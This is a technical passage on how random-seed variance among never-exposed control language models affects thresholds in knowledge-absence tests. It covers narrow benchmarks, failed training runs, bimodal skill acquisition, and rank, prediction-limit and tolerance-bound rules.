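### Small and narrow tests

Scores vary most on tests that have few questions or examine one narrow behavior. Sellam and colleagues also tested their MNLI models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts such as assuming that one sentence follows from another because it uses the same words. On the pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, models from different pretraining seeds agreed only 81.9% of the time, and their accuracy spanned nearly 20 points. Testing only on ordinary MNLI questions would have revealed little of this variation.

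The PolyPythias models varied widely on measures of gender bias. One measure, from the CrowS-Pairs benchmark, compares the probabilities a model gives to a stereotyped sentence and to a version without the stereotype. Another compares the probabilities of male and female words in simple template sentences. Van der Wal and colleagues think the large variance reflects unreliable measurement, caused by small benchmarks and poor questions, rather than real differences in bias.

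On Winogender, large differences between pretraining seeds remained after averaging over several classifiers, so poor measurement can't be the whole explanation. An absence test can have both unreliable measurement and real differences between models. Either can push a never-exposed model above the threshold, producing a false positive. Better questions can fix unreliable measurement, but they can't remove real differences between the controls.

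The three Marin models show that even a large test can vary if it is narrow. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested them on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark in which the model should give a higher probability to the correct sentence of a pair. Overall scores were 79.7, 80.2 and 81.3, a range of 1.6 points, compared with 0.5 for the average over ten other benchmarks. The results for individual groups of constructions differed much more:

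| BLiMP group | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Words such as "ever" that need a negative context** | 58.5 | 66.1 | 66.5 | 8.0 |
| **Quantifiers** | 77.8 | 72.4 | 79.3 | 6.9 |
| **Agreement between determiner and noun ("this book")** | 96.0 | 95.3 | 96.2 | 0.9 |
| **All twelve groups** | 79.7 | 80.2 | 81.3 | 1.6 |

Chance errors on individual questions can't explain the gaps of 7 or 8 points. BLiMP has 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 constructions, so they would shift a group's score by only about a point. But all the pairs for one construction follow the same template, so a model that handles the construction badly will get many of them wrong together. These shared errors make the second sum in the variance formula large.

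BLiMP scores also fluctuate during a single run. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured the effect of their warm-up in twelve settings, both at the last checkpoint and as an average over six checkpoints. For the ten-benchmark average, the two estimates differed by a mean of 0.54 points and never had opposite signs. For BLiMP, they differed by a mean of 1.50 points and had opposite signs in half of the settings. The range of 1.6 points between seeds comes from scores averaged over checkpoints, so the final scores of three models could easily be further apart.

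The questions in an absence test are similarly related because they all concern one body of knowledge. A control model that happens to have learned a useful fact from a neighboring field may score higher on many of them at once. Adding another thousand questions about the same subject would not reduce that part of the spread.

### Probe scores

The best evidence that probe results can be stable also comes from PolyPythias. van der Wal and colleagues trained probes on all five sizes of model for seven tasks, in which the probe had to identify:

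- a word's part of speech
- the grammatical relations between words
- names of people, places and organizations
- which expressions refer to the same thing
- the type of meaning a word has, from 69 categories
- whether a text is positive or negative
- the topic of a document

For each token, they combined the activations from every layer of the model into a weighted average. A linear classifier then predicted the label from this average. They trained the averaging weights and the classifier together.

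An ordinary probe can learn to match labels even to random activations, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe's own learning. To prevent this, the researchers used minimum description length, which measures how long a message must be to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message contains the classifier and the information needed to correct its mistakes, and its total length is the codelength. Training minimizes the codelength, which penalizes both wrong predictions and a complicated classifier. If the model has already organized the information clearly, a simple classifier is enough and the message is short.

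The researchers reported macro-F1 and a codelength ratio. The F1 score for a label combines the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct and the share of the label's true cases that the probe finds. Macro-F1 averages these scores over all labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The codelength ratio is the codelength for the trained model divided by the codelength for the same model before training, so a value near 0 means that training made the information much easier to read out.

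Both scores developed very similarly across seeds and model sizes. They began to improve around step 1,000 and leveled off by about step 10,000 for most tasks, although the smallest models were less stable after that. Larger models had higher macro-F1 scores. Final codelength ratios were similar at all sizes for grammatical tasks, but for tasks about meaning, models above 100 million parameters reached ratios 5 to 10 percentage points lower than smaller models did.

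This is strong evidence that probe results don't always vary widely between seeds. It covers seven tasks and many more models than most probing studies, and van der Wal and colleagues looked for instability. Testers should expect fairly consistent scores if their probe has plenty of labeled examples and measures something that all the models learn.

The Winogender results don't contradict this, because the probes there varied in their bias scores, not in their accuracy. The bias score was calculated from the pattern of errors across only 60 occupations, and the probes were trained on ordinary text but tested on template sentences. Probe results seem to be stable when they measure how well a model represents something common, and less stable when they measure a side effect, such as a pattern of errors, on a small test set that differs from the probe's training data.

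Seeds agree well on the seven PolyPythias tasks, but those results don't show whether they would agree as well on an absence test. The tasks involve features of language, such as parts of speech, that appear in nearly every document, so every seed has ample data from which to learn them. Controls in an absence test have by definition not seen the relevant documents, so a probe can detect only what they learned from other text.

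### Rare words and small models

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the models' predictions directly instead of their benchmark scores. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The researchers measured the difference between two models' predictions *p* and *q* by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

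KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σₛ *p*(*s*) log[*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)],

where the sum covers all tokens *s*. It is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. If only two tokens are possible, and one model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

They applied this to five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size, using 4,662 tokens of text held out from training. At first, every model gives all tokens nearly the same probability, so the seeds differ little. Between about steps 16 and 256, the models learn how common each token is, and their predictions become more alike. They then begin to use the context in different ways, and their predictions diverge sharply until about step 2,000. After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again. The smallest models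 never do, and they finish about as far apart as they began.

Each model's predictions improved throughout, even while the seeds were diverging. Two models that perform well on average may therefore not have learned the same things. Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar late pattern in BERT models from the MultiBERTs release, and a broadly similar one when they used BLiMP sentence pairs instead of ordinary text.

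Divergence depended heavily on the word to be predicted. When the next token was common, the seeds stayed fairly close together after the early phases, but when it was rare, they ended training further apart than they started. Predictions also differed more for content words, such as nouns and adjectives, than for function words, such as "the" and "of". Because rare words are mostly content words, the researchers fitted a regression that included both properties and model size, and found that frequency still had its own effect.

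The sample was only five seeds and a few thousand tokens of mostly English text. The five runs at 410 million parameters included one of the two unstable runs, which probably made the largest models look less alike than they usually are. They still became more alike than the small models did.

These results suggest, but do not show, that control models will vary more on a test of rare technical knowledge than on a general benchmark. Such a test contains many rare content words, including the names of viral strains, reagents and laboratory methods. The PolyPythias models had seen some text of the kind they had to predict. Never-exposed controls have seen less of the relevant text, or none, so their training data constrain their predictions less, which leaves more room for seeds to differ.

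The effect on scores might still be small, because models can make very different predictions and all be wrong. Controls that only guess will all score near chance, however much they disagree. Multiple-choice questions also supply the rare terms, so the model only has to choose between them. Differences between seeds are a greater concern for tests that ask the model to write out a technical answer, or that measure the probability it gives to one, because those scores depend directly on the model's predictions for rare words.

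Larger models may also vary less between seeds. The larger PolyPythias models became more alike in late training, and controls for a modern system would have far more than 410 million parameters. But the Marin models had 3 billion parameters and still differed by 8 points on one group of grammar questions, so a tester can't assume that large controls will score alike on a narrow test.

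## Outlier runs and abilities that only some seeds acquire

The mean and standard deviation describe control scores well when the scores cluster around one value. They can mislead when a training run fails, because a single very low score lowers the mean and greatly increases the standard deviation. They can also mislead when only some seeds acquire a useful skill, because the scores then form two clusters and the mean can fall between them, where no model scores.

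### Failed runs

The best-documented failures are two PolyPythias runs at 410 million parameters, seeds 3 and 4, whose loss suddenly jumped during training. Van der Wal and colleagues searched all fifty models for outliers by comparing each model's final accuracy with the mean for the ten seeds of its size, on the four benchmarks where the models beat chance. They report that only these two models were more than two standard deviations from the mean, and that only these two runs had loss spikes.

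The two models' predictions are also unusual. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares the finished 410-million-parameter models and reports much larger divergences between either of these seeds and the rest. It excludes both models from its summary of how much seeds differ.

Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for signs of failure in the weights. At each checkpoint, they computed 14 statistics, such as the average size of the weights and the spread of their singular values (which measure how strongly a weight matrix stretches its input in different directions). They fitted a hidden Markov model with five hidden states, numbered 0 to 4, to these statistics. The model assumes that a run is always in one of these states, that each state tends to produce certain values of the statistics, and that the run moves between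 states with fixed probabilities. A run's training map is the sequence of states it passes through.

The stable runs moved through the states in order. Seeds 3 and 4 entered state 2 early, then jumped straight from state 2 to state 4 as their largest singular values grew. They later fell back to an earlier state as the spread of the singular values collapsed, and their accuracy dropped sharply at the same time. No other run at any size fell back like this. The maps of the two failing runs looked abnormal long before their benchmark scores did.

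An early warning would let a tester stop a failing control and save compute. To see whether the maps could provide one, van der Wal and colleagues counted how many checkpoints each run spent in each state and used the counts to predict its final accuracy. For the 410-million-parameter models, the counts explained 99% of the variance, but most of that variance comes from seed 4, so the result mainly shows that the maps can identify one very bad run. At 160 million parameters, where no run failed, the counts explained only 3%. Predicting the failures reliably also took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so stopping a run at that point would save at most 16% of its compute.

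### Why a two-deviation rule can miss them

An outlier inflates the standard deviation that the rule uses to judge it. Suppose one of *n* scores lies a distance *d* from the mean. The other *n* − 1 deviations must add up to −*d*, so their squares add up to at least *d*²/(*n* − 1). Adding *d*² and dividing by *n* − 1 gives a sample variance *s*² of at least *nd*²/(*n* − 1)², and therefore

*d*/*s* ≤ (*n* − 1)/√*n*.

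With five controls, none can lie more than 4/√5, or about 1.79, sample standard deviations from their mean, so a two-deviation rule can never flag an outlier. With ten controls, the limit is 2.85.

Two failed runs can also make each other harder to detect. By similar algebra, two of ten scores cannot both lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, so the rule can only have caught seeds 3 and 4 on different benchmarks. It is a little surprising that it caught seed 3 at all, because seed 4 did so badly that seed 3 looks almost normal by comparison. Van der Wal and colleagues published a regression result for each seed, which they label a coefficient but which behaves like the predicted score in standard deviations. It is −2.80 for seed 4 and only −0.57 for seed 3.

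Failures can be more common than in PolyPythias. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight models with the design of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, changing only the initial weights and data order, and three failed. The table shows their perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better), their accuracy on LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, and a score for how well a unit's weights reveal which inputs drive it.

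| Seed | Outcome | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy (%) | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Converged | 19.00 | 26.7 | 34.6 |
| **2** | Converged | 19.02 | 24.8 | 35.4 |
| **3** | Converged | 19.09 | 27.4 | 33.6 |
| **4** | Converged | 19.10 | 27.2 | 35.5 |
| **5** | Converged | 19.65 | 25.8 | 38.4 |
| **6** | Failed | 21.62 | 20.9 | 48.7 |
| **7** | Failed | 24.39 | 21.4 | 40.7 |
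| **8** | Failed | 39.51 | 15.2 | 49.2 |

On LAMBADA, a rule that flags runs more than two standard deviations from the mean flags none of the failed runs, because even seed 8 is slightly less than two standard deviations below it. On perplexity, the rule flags only seed 8. Seed 7 clearly failed, but its perplexity is just a quarter of a standard deviation above the mean.

A rule based on medians works better, because a few extreme values barely move a median. The tester finds the median perplexity, then the median distance of the eight runs from it, and multiplies that distance by 1.4826 to match the standard deviation when scores follow a bell curve. In these units, the failed runs lie 4.1, 9.3 and 37 above the median, while the converged runs all lie within 0.7 of it.

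### Scores with two peaks

Scores can form two clusters even when no run fails. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that this explains why many abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. At a given size, some seeds learn the skill and others do not. The share that learn it changes gradually with size, but a researcher who trains one model per size sees a sudden jump.

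Checking this takes dozens of runs per recipe, which requires too much compute for large models. Zhao and colleagues therefore started from two already trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then continued training the whole model on mixtures of news text and MMLU training questions. They used 80 random replacements per mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for the larger model's range of mixtures.

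| Model | MMLU share of training data | MMLU accuracy across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5 billion** | 5% | Most near 0% |
| **0.5 billion** | 10% | Two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or more |
| **0.5 billion** | Over 20% | All around 25% or higher |
| **1.5 billion** | 10% | All around 25% or higher |

The models near 0% scored below random guessing because they had not learned to answer with one of the letters, so the two clusters reflect test-taking skill more than knowledge of the subjects. A knowledge-absence test with lettered options could split never-exposed controls in the same way.

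The clusters remained when the researchers measured the models' loss on MMLU instead of scoring answers as right or wrong, so the scoring method did not create them. The dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest one with a single peak, gave a *p*-value below 0.001. The training loss of the same 80 models formed one smooth peak, so a tester could not have detected the clusters from the loss curves.

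These models shared almost all their starting weights, so the experiment does not show how often complete retraining would produce two clusters. Zhao and colleagues did find two clusters among small models trained from scratch to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a wrong rule, which moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "The dog that can't swim does bark", the correct rule moves "does" and the wrong one moves "can't". On sentences like this, a model scores 100% if it has learned the correct rule and 0% if it has learned the wrong one.

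The researchers trained each design with 80 seeds. When 90% of the accompanying statements had a structure that favors the correct rule, most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70%, apparently because they were too small to learn either rule consistently. Increasing model size removed the split in the MMLU experiment but created one here, so larger controls do not guarantee a single cluster.

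### Why only some seeds learn a skill

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause inside the Pythia models, using ten seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes. In one task, the model reads a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and has to supply the missing number. They counted the skill as learned if the finished model gave the right token the highest probability, then searched the checkpoints for the first one where this happened.

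Some of the smaller models never learned to copy the string, while all ten seeds did at 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds of the same size. Within a single run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two neighboring checkpoints. The researchers found similar jumps when models had to complete a repeated word, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people a sentence referred to. Most seeds lacked the last skill even at about the size of GPT-2 small.

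Their explanation involves attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier tokens to use at each position. To copy a string, for example, one head has to attend to the previous token and another has to locate the matching place in the first copy. These patterns are sparse, meaning only a few of the many earlier tokens matter. Until a model learns the right pattern, partial progress helps little.

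To test this, Baherwani and colleagues compared the checkpoints just before and just after a skill appeared:

1. They ran the later checkpoint on the task and recorded where each attention head looked.
2. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same text, forcing one head at a time to look where it would look later.
3. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer, leaving out heads that had mainly learned to look at the first token.
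4. They forced the 16 highest-ranked heads to use their later patterns together.

The last step recovered most of the improvement. Apart from the attention patterns, the earlier checkpoint evidently had nearly everything the task required. Forcing the patterns in fewer heads recovered less, so the skill depended on several heads working together.

The researchers also trained small models on artificial tasks where they knew the correct pattern. On one task, models given long inputs made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased the attention toward the correct tokens, the models began learning after about 100 steps. Adding attention heads also helped, perhaps because each head can find the pattern separately, so having more heads makes it more likely that one will. That would explain why larger models learn such skills more reliably.

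The evidence from language models covers simple skills and models below 1 billion parameters. A modern model would learn to copy a string with any seed. Differences between seeds are more likely in skills that a model is only just able to learn, but nobody has measured how common they are among large models.

### When all the controls miss a group

General skills matter to an absence test because they can raise a control's score without giving it the knowledge in question. A model that is good at using examples in its prompt, for instance, will gain more from an elicitation attack that supplies examples. If a share *q* of seeds acquires such a skill, the probability that *n* independently trained controls all lack it is

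(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Share of seeds with the skill | 5 controls | 10 controls | 20 controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| **10%** | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| **20%** | 33% | 11% | 1% |

In a hypothetical test, 90% of never-exposed models score about 40% and the 10% with a helpful skill score about 52%, with a standard deviation of 2 points within each group. If the tester trains five controls, there is a 59% chance that all of them come from the lower group. The tester would then see scores clustered around 40% and might set the threshold at 46%, three standard deviations higher, expecting a false positive about once in 700 tests. But nearly every model with the skill will exceed 46%, so the real false-positive rate is about 10%, and the tester can't detect this from the controls' scores.

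If 10% of seeds produce a skilled model, a tester needs 29 controls to have at least a 95% chance of including one. Ten controls will include exactly one skilled model 39% of the time. Its score of 52% will look like an outlier, and if the tester removes it, the remaining controls will give no evidence that the higher-scoring group exists.

### Whether to discard a failed run

Keeping failed runs among the controls can hide real knowledge. Suppose the eight GPT-2-style models were the controls, LAMBADA were the absence test, and the model under test scored 30%. The five converged models average 26.4% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so 30% is 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. With the three failed runs included, the mean falls to 23.7% and the standard deviation rises to 4.2 points. The score is then only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the tester would probably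 not find it unusual.

Failed runs can also cause false positives if the threshold is the highest control score. A sound model has a 1 in 9 chance of beating eight sound controls. If three of the eight are failed runs that always score lowest, the model only has to beat the other five, and its chance rises to 1 in 6. A tester who counts all eight controls will therefore underestimate the false-positive rate.

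Excluding failed runs makes sense because developers don't usually release failed models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the training of a family of open models with up to 375 billion parameters. When the largest model's loss spiked, its developers usually resumed from the latest checkpoint, but 40 times they went further back. In the first phase of training, 69% of the spikes occurred on stretches that the developers later discarded. The finished model had therefore been selected based on its training loss, and its controls should be selected the same way.

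Choosing which runs to exclude after seeing their scores on the absence test is risky. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured the effect in image experiments. They compared new images with a reference set that was supposed to contain only normal ones but included some outliers, and aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%. Leaving the outliers in made the test too cautious, with rates of 0.4% to 0.8%. Removing as many of the highest-scoring images as there were outliers raised the rate to between 1.7% and 3.6%, because some of the removed images were normal.

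When the threshold is the highest score among ten sound controls, a new sound model has a 1/11 chance of exceeding it. If the tester drops the top control because it looks suspicious, the new model only has to beat the second best, and the chance doubles to 2/11.

The remedy is to set the exclusion rule before anyone runs the absence test, and to base it on training loss alone. A low score on the absence test doesn't reliably show that a run failed. The failed GPT-2-style models all scored higher than the converged ones on the interpretability measure. Seed 4 of the 410-million-parameter Pythia models, the worst of its group on ordinary benchmarks, was one of only seven models that solved every copying example used by Baherwani and colleagues.

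Loss at the end of training is a better basis for excluding a run than whether its loss spiked. *K2-Horizon* counts a spike when the loss rises more than five units above its recent median, using the same median-based units as in the perplexity example. By that definition, every model in the family had between 30 and 403 spikes in the training history that led to the finished model, and most were brief. The cut-off for final loss should be chosen in advance, and the choice can matter. On the perplexities in the table, a cut-off of 3 units removes all three failed runs, but a cut-off of 5 keeps one of them, seed 6.

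The same exclusion rule has to apply to the model under test. If the rule uses a median, the tester should calculate it from all the runs, including that model, so that the rule applies equally to the model and the controls. A model that fails the rule needs a different comparison, because the remaining controls no longer represent runs like it. The tester can replace excluded controls with new seeds but should still publish the excluded runs' scores, as Oskin did.

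A surprisingly high control score is worth investigating because forbidden text may have leaked into that run's training data. Bashari and colleagues found that the false-positive rate stayed close to 1% or below when they checked the highest-scoring images and removed only the confirmed outliers. But their guarantee depends on a large reference set, so with only ten controls it is safer to check the training data of all of them.

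A rule based on loss will not remove some large differences between controls. The 1.3-billion-parameter models in *Physics of Language Models* had fairly stable perplexity but very different benchmark scores. The two MMLU clusters were not visible in training loss either. Controls like these should stay in the set, because the next never-exposed model could fall in either cluster.

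## Turning control scores into a threshold

Suppose a tester has fixed the exclusion rule and scored ten never-exposed controls. Their scores, in percent, are 25, 26, 26, 27, 27, 28, 28, 29, 29 and 30, with a mean of 27.5 and a standard deviation of 1.58. The model under test scores 31, which is only one point above the highest control, and an eleventh control might have scored 31 too.

Statisticians have three standard rules for judging one new score against a small reference group. With these invented numbers and a false-positive rate of 5%, the tester would declare the knowledge present under only one of them.

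### The rank rule

The rank rule counts the controls that did at least as well as the tested model. With *n* controls,

*p* = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high)/(*n* + 1).

The tester declares the knowledge present if *p* is at most the chosen false-positive rate α. None of the ten controls reached 31, so *p* is 1/11, or about 0.09. That is low enough for an α of 10% but not for 5%.

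The rule assumes only that the tested model and the controls are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, which means that swapping their labels would not change the joint distribution of their scores. Models from the same recipe with independently chosen seeds meet this condition. The scores can have one peak or two, or a long tail. The proof takes four steps:

1. Give each of the *n* + 1 models a rank *R*, the number of models (itself included) that score at least as high as it does. The tested model's *p* is then *R*/(*n* + 1).
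2. For any whole number *k*, at most *k* models can have a rank of *k* or less. The lowest-scoring model in that group has all the others at or above it, so its rank is at least the size of the group.
3. Under exchangeability, the tested model is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1 models. The chance that its rank is *k* or less is therefore at most *k*/(*n* + 1).
4. Set *k* to α(*n* + 1), rounded down. Then *p* ≤ α exactly when *R* ≤ *k*, and this has a probability of at most α.

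The tested model must score higher than the *k*th highest control, where *k* is α(*n* + 1) rounded down. At 10%, α(*n* + 1) is 1.1, so *k* is 1 and the threshold is the top control's score, 30. At 5%, *k* is 0 and no threshold exists. Because *p* cannot fall below 1/(*n* + 1), lower rates need more controls. With the current number, the tester could not declare the knowledge present at 5% even if the tested model scored 100.

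The 1 in the numerator stands for the tested model itself. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show what happens when researchers leave it out and use the plain share of reference scores that are at least as high. In the example that share is 0/10, which looks like overwhelming evidence. But the real false-positive rate of this shortcut is

(⌊*n*α⌋ + 1)/(*n* + 1),

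where ⌊*n*α⌋ is *n*α rounded down. With ten controls, a tester who asks for a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 actually gets 1 in 11. Phipson and Smyth were writing about genetics, where researchers shuffle the labels on their samples to see what scores arise by chance. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would get a *p*-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple tests would remove them.

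The formula also requires the comparisons to be distinct. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves it for shuffled data on the condition that no shuffle is equivalent to another or to the original data. For control models, this means that attacking each of five controls twice still gives only five controls. If the attack adds little noise, a never-exposed model that beats all five controls will usually beat all ten scores, so its chance of beating all ten is about 1 in 6, rather than the 1 in 11 given by the formula with *n* = 10.

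Extra questions cannot replace extra models either. Writers who want to prove that a company trained a model on their text often estimate the false-positive rate by running their test on other texts that the model can't have seen. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample to this method, in which a low loss on a text counts as proof of training. Half of all models that never saw the writers' text have a low loss on it anyway, but these models always have a high loss on the other unseen texts. The check on the other texts finds no false positives, although the real rate is one half.

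### The prediction limit

Because the rank rule uses only the order of the scores, *p* would be 1/11 whether the tested model scored 31 or 60. If control scores follow a bell curve, their spread shows how surprising each of those scores would be. A prediction limit uses this information:

*x̄* + *t*(*n* − 1, 1 − α) · *s* · √(1 + 1/*n*).

Here *x̄* is the mean of the control scores and *s* is their standard deviation. The multiplier *t*(*n* − 1, 1 − α) is the value that a draw from Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α.

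To derive the formula, let *Y* be the score of a new never-exposed model, and let σ be the true standard deviation between seeds. *Y* varies around the true mean with variance σ², and *x̄* varies around it with variance σ²/*n*, so their difference *Y* − *x̄* has variance σ²(1 + 1/*n*). Dividing the difference by its true standard deviation would give a standard normal distribution, but the tester knows only the estimate *s*. Using *s* instead of σ gives Student's *t* distribution, whose heavier tails account for the error in *s*.

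With ten controls, the multiplier for 5% is 1.833, so the limit is 27.5 + 1.833 × 1.58 × √1.1, or 30.5. The tested model scored 31, which is above the limit, so the tester declares the knowledge present. The corresponding *p*-value is 0.032.

Proschan (1952), in *Confidence and Tolerance Intervals for the Normal Distribution*, credits the two-sided version of this rule to Samuel Wilks, who published it in 1941, and derives the one-sided version from it. In one of Proschan's examples, a trial run of 40 electron tubes has a mean of 12.25 on a critical measurement and a standard deviation of 0.68. The limit that 99% of tubes will fall below, on average, is 12.25 + 2.455 × 0.68, or 13.92.

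Neuropsychologists use the same test to compare one patient with a small group of healthy people, as Crawford and Howell proposed in 1998. According to the CBU statistics Wiki's *Comparing a single (patient) score to controls*, the test is more conservative than the one-sample *t*-test because it assumes the patient's score varies as much as the controls' scores do. The one-sample test treats the patient's score as fixed.

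The choice makes a large difference in the example. A one-sample test divides the gap of 3.5 points by the standard error of the mean, 1.58/√10 = 0.5, which gives *t* = 7.0 and a *p*-value of about 0.00003. This is strong evidence that never-exposed models do not average 31. But the tester wants to know whether a single never-exposed model could score 31, and the test for that question gives a *t* of only 2.1.

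### The tolerance bound

A 5% prediction limit has a false-positive rate of 5% only on average over all the sets of controls that a tester might have trained. If a thousand testers each trained ten controls and computed their own limit, some would happen to get controls with low or closely bunched scores, and their limits would be too low. If scores follow a bell curve, about 35% of the testers would end up with a limit that more than 5% of never-exposed models exceed, and they would have no way of knowing it.

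The rank rule has the same weakness. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies it for spotting unusual data points and warns that the rule's guarantee may not satisfy someone who has one reference set and many points to test. The paper develops stricter *p*-values that are valid for at least a stated share of researchers, and traces the idea back to Wilks's work on tolerance regions.

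A tolerance bound gives this stronger guarantee for bell-curve scores. With a stated confidence γ, no more than a share α of all possible never-exposed models exceeds it. The formula is

*x̄* + *k* · *s*,

and the work lies in finding *k*. Let *z* be the point on the standard bell curve with a share α above it (1.645 for 5%). If μ is the true mean, exactly the right threshold would be μ + *z*σ. The bound is high enough if *x̄* + *ks* ≥ μ + *z*σ, which we can rearrange as

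(*U* + *z*√*n*)/(*s*/σ) ≤ *k*√*n*,

where *U* = √*n*(μ − *x̄*)/σ follows a standard bell curve. The left side then follows the noncentral *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality *z*√*n*. For the inequality to hold with probability γ, *k*√*n* must equal that distribution's γ quantile, so *k* is the quantile divided by √*n*.

For ten controls, a 5% false-positive rate and 95% confidence, *k* is 2.911. The bound is 27.5 + 2.911 × 1.58, or 32.1. The tested model scored 31, which is below the bound, so the tester does not declare the knowledge present.

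A tester should compute *k* from the noncentral *t* distribution, because a common approximation is inaccurate for small samples. *Tolerance intervals for a normal distribution*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's statistics handbook, compares the two methods for a bound that covers 90% of cases with 99% confidence. Both give a *k* of 1.87 with 43 measurements, but with six, the approximation gives 5.28 and the noncentral *t* gives 4.41.

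Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo (2021), in *Coverage Intervals*, calculate a prediction interval and a tolerance interval from the same 16 measurements of the iron content of an ore powder that NIST sells in bottles. The average was 67.10%. The 95% prediction interval for a single bottle runs from 66.07% to 68.14%. The tolerance interval, which covers 90% of all bottles with 95% confidence, is slightly wider, from 65.95% to 68.25%. A customer buying one bottle needs the prediction interval, while someone making a claim about the whole stock needs the tolerance interval.

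### Why the rules disagree and when to use each

The table shows four possible thresholds for the ten controls. The last two columns describe what would happen over many sets of ten controls if scores follow a bell curve.

| Rule | Threshold | Verdict on a score of 31 | Average false-positive rate | Chance that the real rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest control (rank rule at 10%)** | 30.0 | Present | 9.1% | 60% |
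| **Mean + 1.645 standard deviations** | 30.1 | Present | 7.6% | 54% |
| **5% prediction limit** | 30.5 | Present | 5.0% | 35% |
| **95%/95% tolerance bound** | 32.1 | Not declared | 1.1% | 5% |

The rank rule and the prediction limit both control the average rate, but the prediction limit can reach 5% with ten controls because it assumes a shape for the part of the distribution that the control scores don't cover. The tolerance bound makes the same assumption, but it is higher than the prediction limit because it must keep the rate within the target for nearly every tester, including those whose controls happened to score low.

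Ten scores are too few to confirm the assumed shape of the distribution. Stoudt and colleagues ran a standard test on their 16 iron measurements and found no evidence against a bell curve (*p* = 0.41), yet a lognormal distribution, which is skewed to the right, fitted the data better. NIST gives the strength of airplane windshield glass as an example where unwarranted assumptions about shape would be particularly dangerous, because a very large share of windshields must be strong enough.

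Scores with two peaks violate the assumption. In the earlier example, a helpful skill lifts 10% of never-exposed models from about 40% to 52%. In the 35% of cases where ten controls include no skilled model, the prediction limit and the tolerance bound will usually both be in the mid-40s, and nearly every skilled model will exceed them. The tolerance bound therefore fails in at least 35% of cases instead of the intended 5%. The prediction limit's average false-positive rate rises from the nominal 5% to roughly 9%. The rank rule's guarantee still holds, because its proof does not depend on the shape of the distribution.

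A developer who wants a verdict on one model, and has no good reason to expect the scores to follow a bell curve, should use the rank rule and train enough controls for the chosen rate. If the budget allows only a few controls and earlier tests of the same kind gave scores with a single, roughly symmetrical peak, the prediction limit is a reasonable choice. In both cases, the tester should choose the rule before seeing the tested model's score, because a tester who chose afterwards could get either verdict in the example.

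The tolerance bound is the right choice when one threshold will be used for many models, as in a company's release policy or a published standard. Every verdict then depends on the same controls. If those controls happened to score low, the error will recur with each new model instead of averaging out.

Testers should also be careful when pooling results from many models that share one control set. Bates and colleagues show that the *p*-values of any two never-exposed models have a correlation of 1/(*n* + 2) when they come from the same *n* controls. This is only 0.08 with ten controls, but the effect accumulates as more models are pooled. Fisher's combination test is a standard way of pooling *p*-values to test whether a group contains any unusual models. With three models per control and large numbers of both, its false-positive rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

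In an absence test, a rule that rarely gives false positives can be the riskier choice, even though statisticians call it conservative. Suppose models with the knowledge score 33 on average in the ten-control example, with the same standard deviation of 1.58. A threshold of 30.5 misses 6% of them, while a threshold of 32.1 misses 29%. A developer who wants to show that a model is safe to publish could make that claim easier to support by choosing the tolerance bound, or by training fewer controls, which raises *k*. A result of "not declared" should therefore come with the threshold and an estimate of how often the test would miss real knowledge.

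A tester who doubts that scores are normally distributed can still get a tolerance bound by setting the threshold at the highest control score. If a share α of models score above a given level, all *n* controls fall below it with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, and the threshold is then too low. With ten controls and α = 5%, the confidence that the threshold is high enough is only 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. In NIST's two-sided version, the range from the lowest to the highest of 25 measurements covers 95% of the population with 36% confidence.

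### Mean plus 1.645 standard deviations

On a bell curve with a known mean and standard deviation, 5% of cases lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The controls' own mean and standard deviation are only estimates, and Proschan warned in 1952 that experimenters who treat such estimates as known values "may be seriously deluding themselves".

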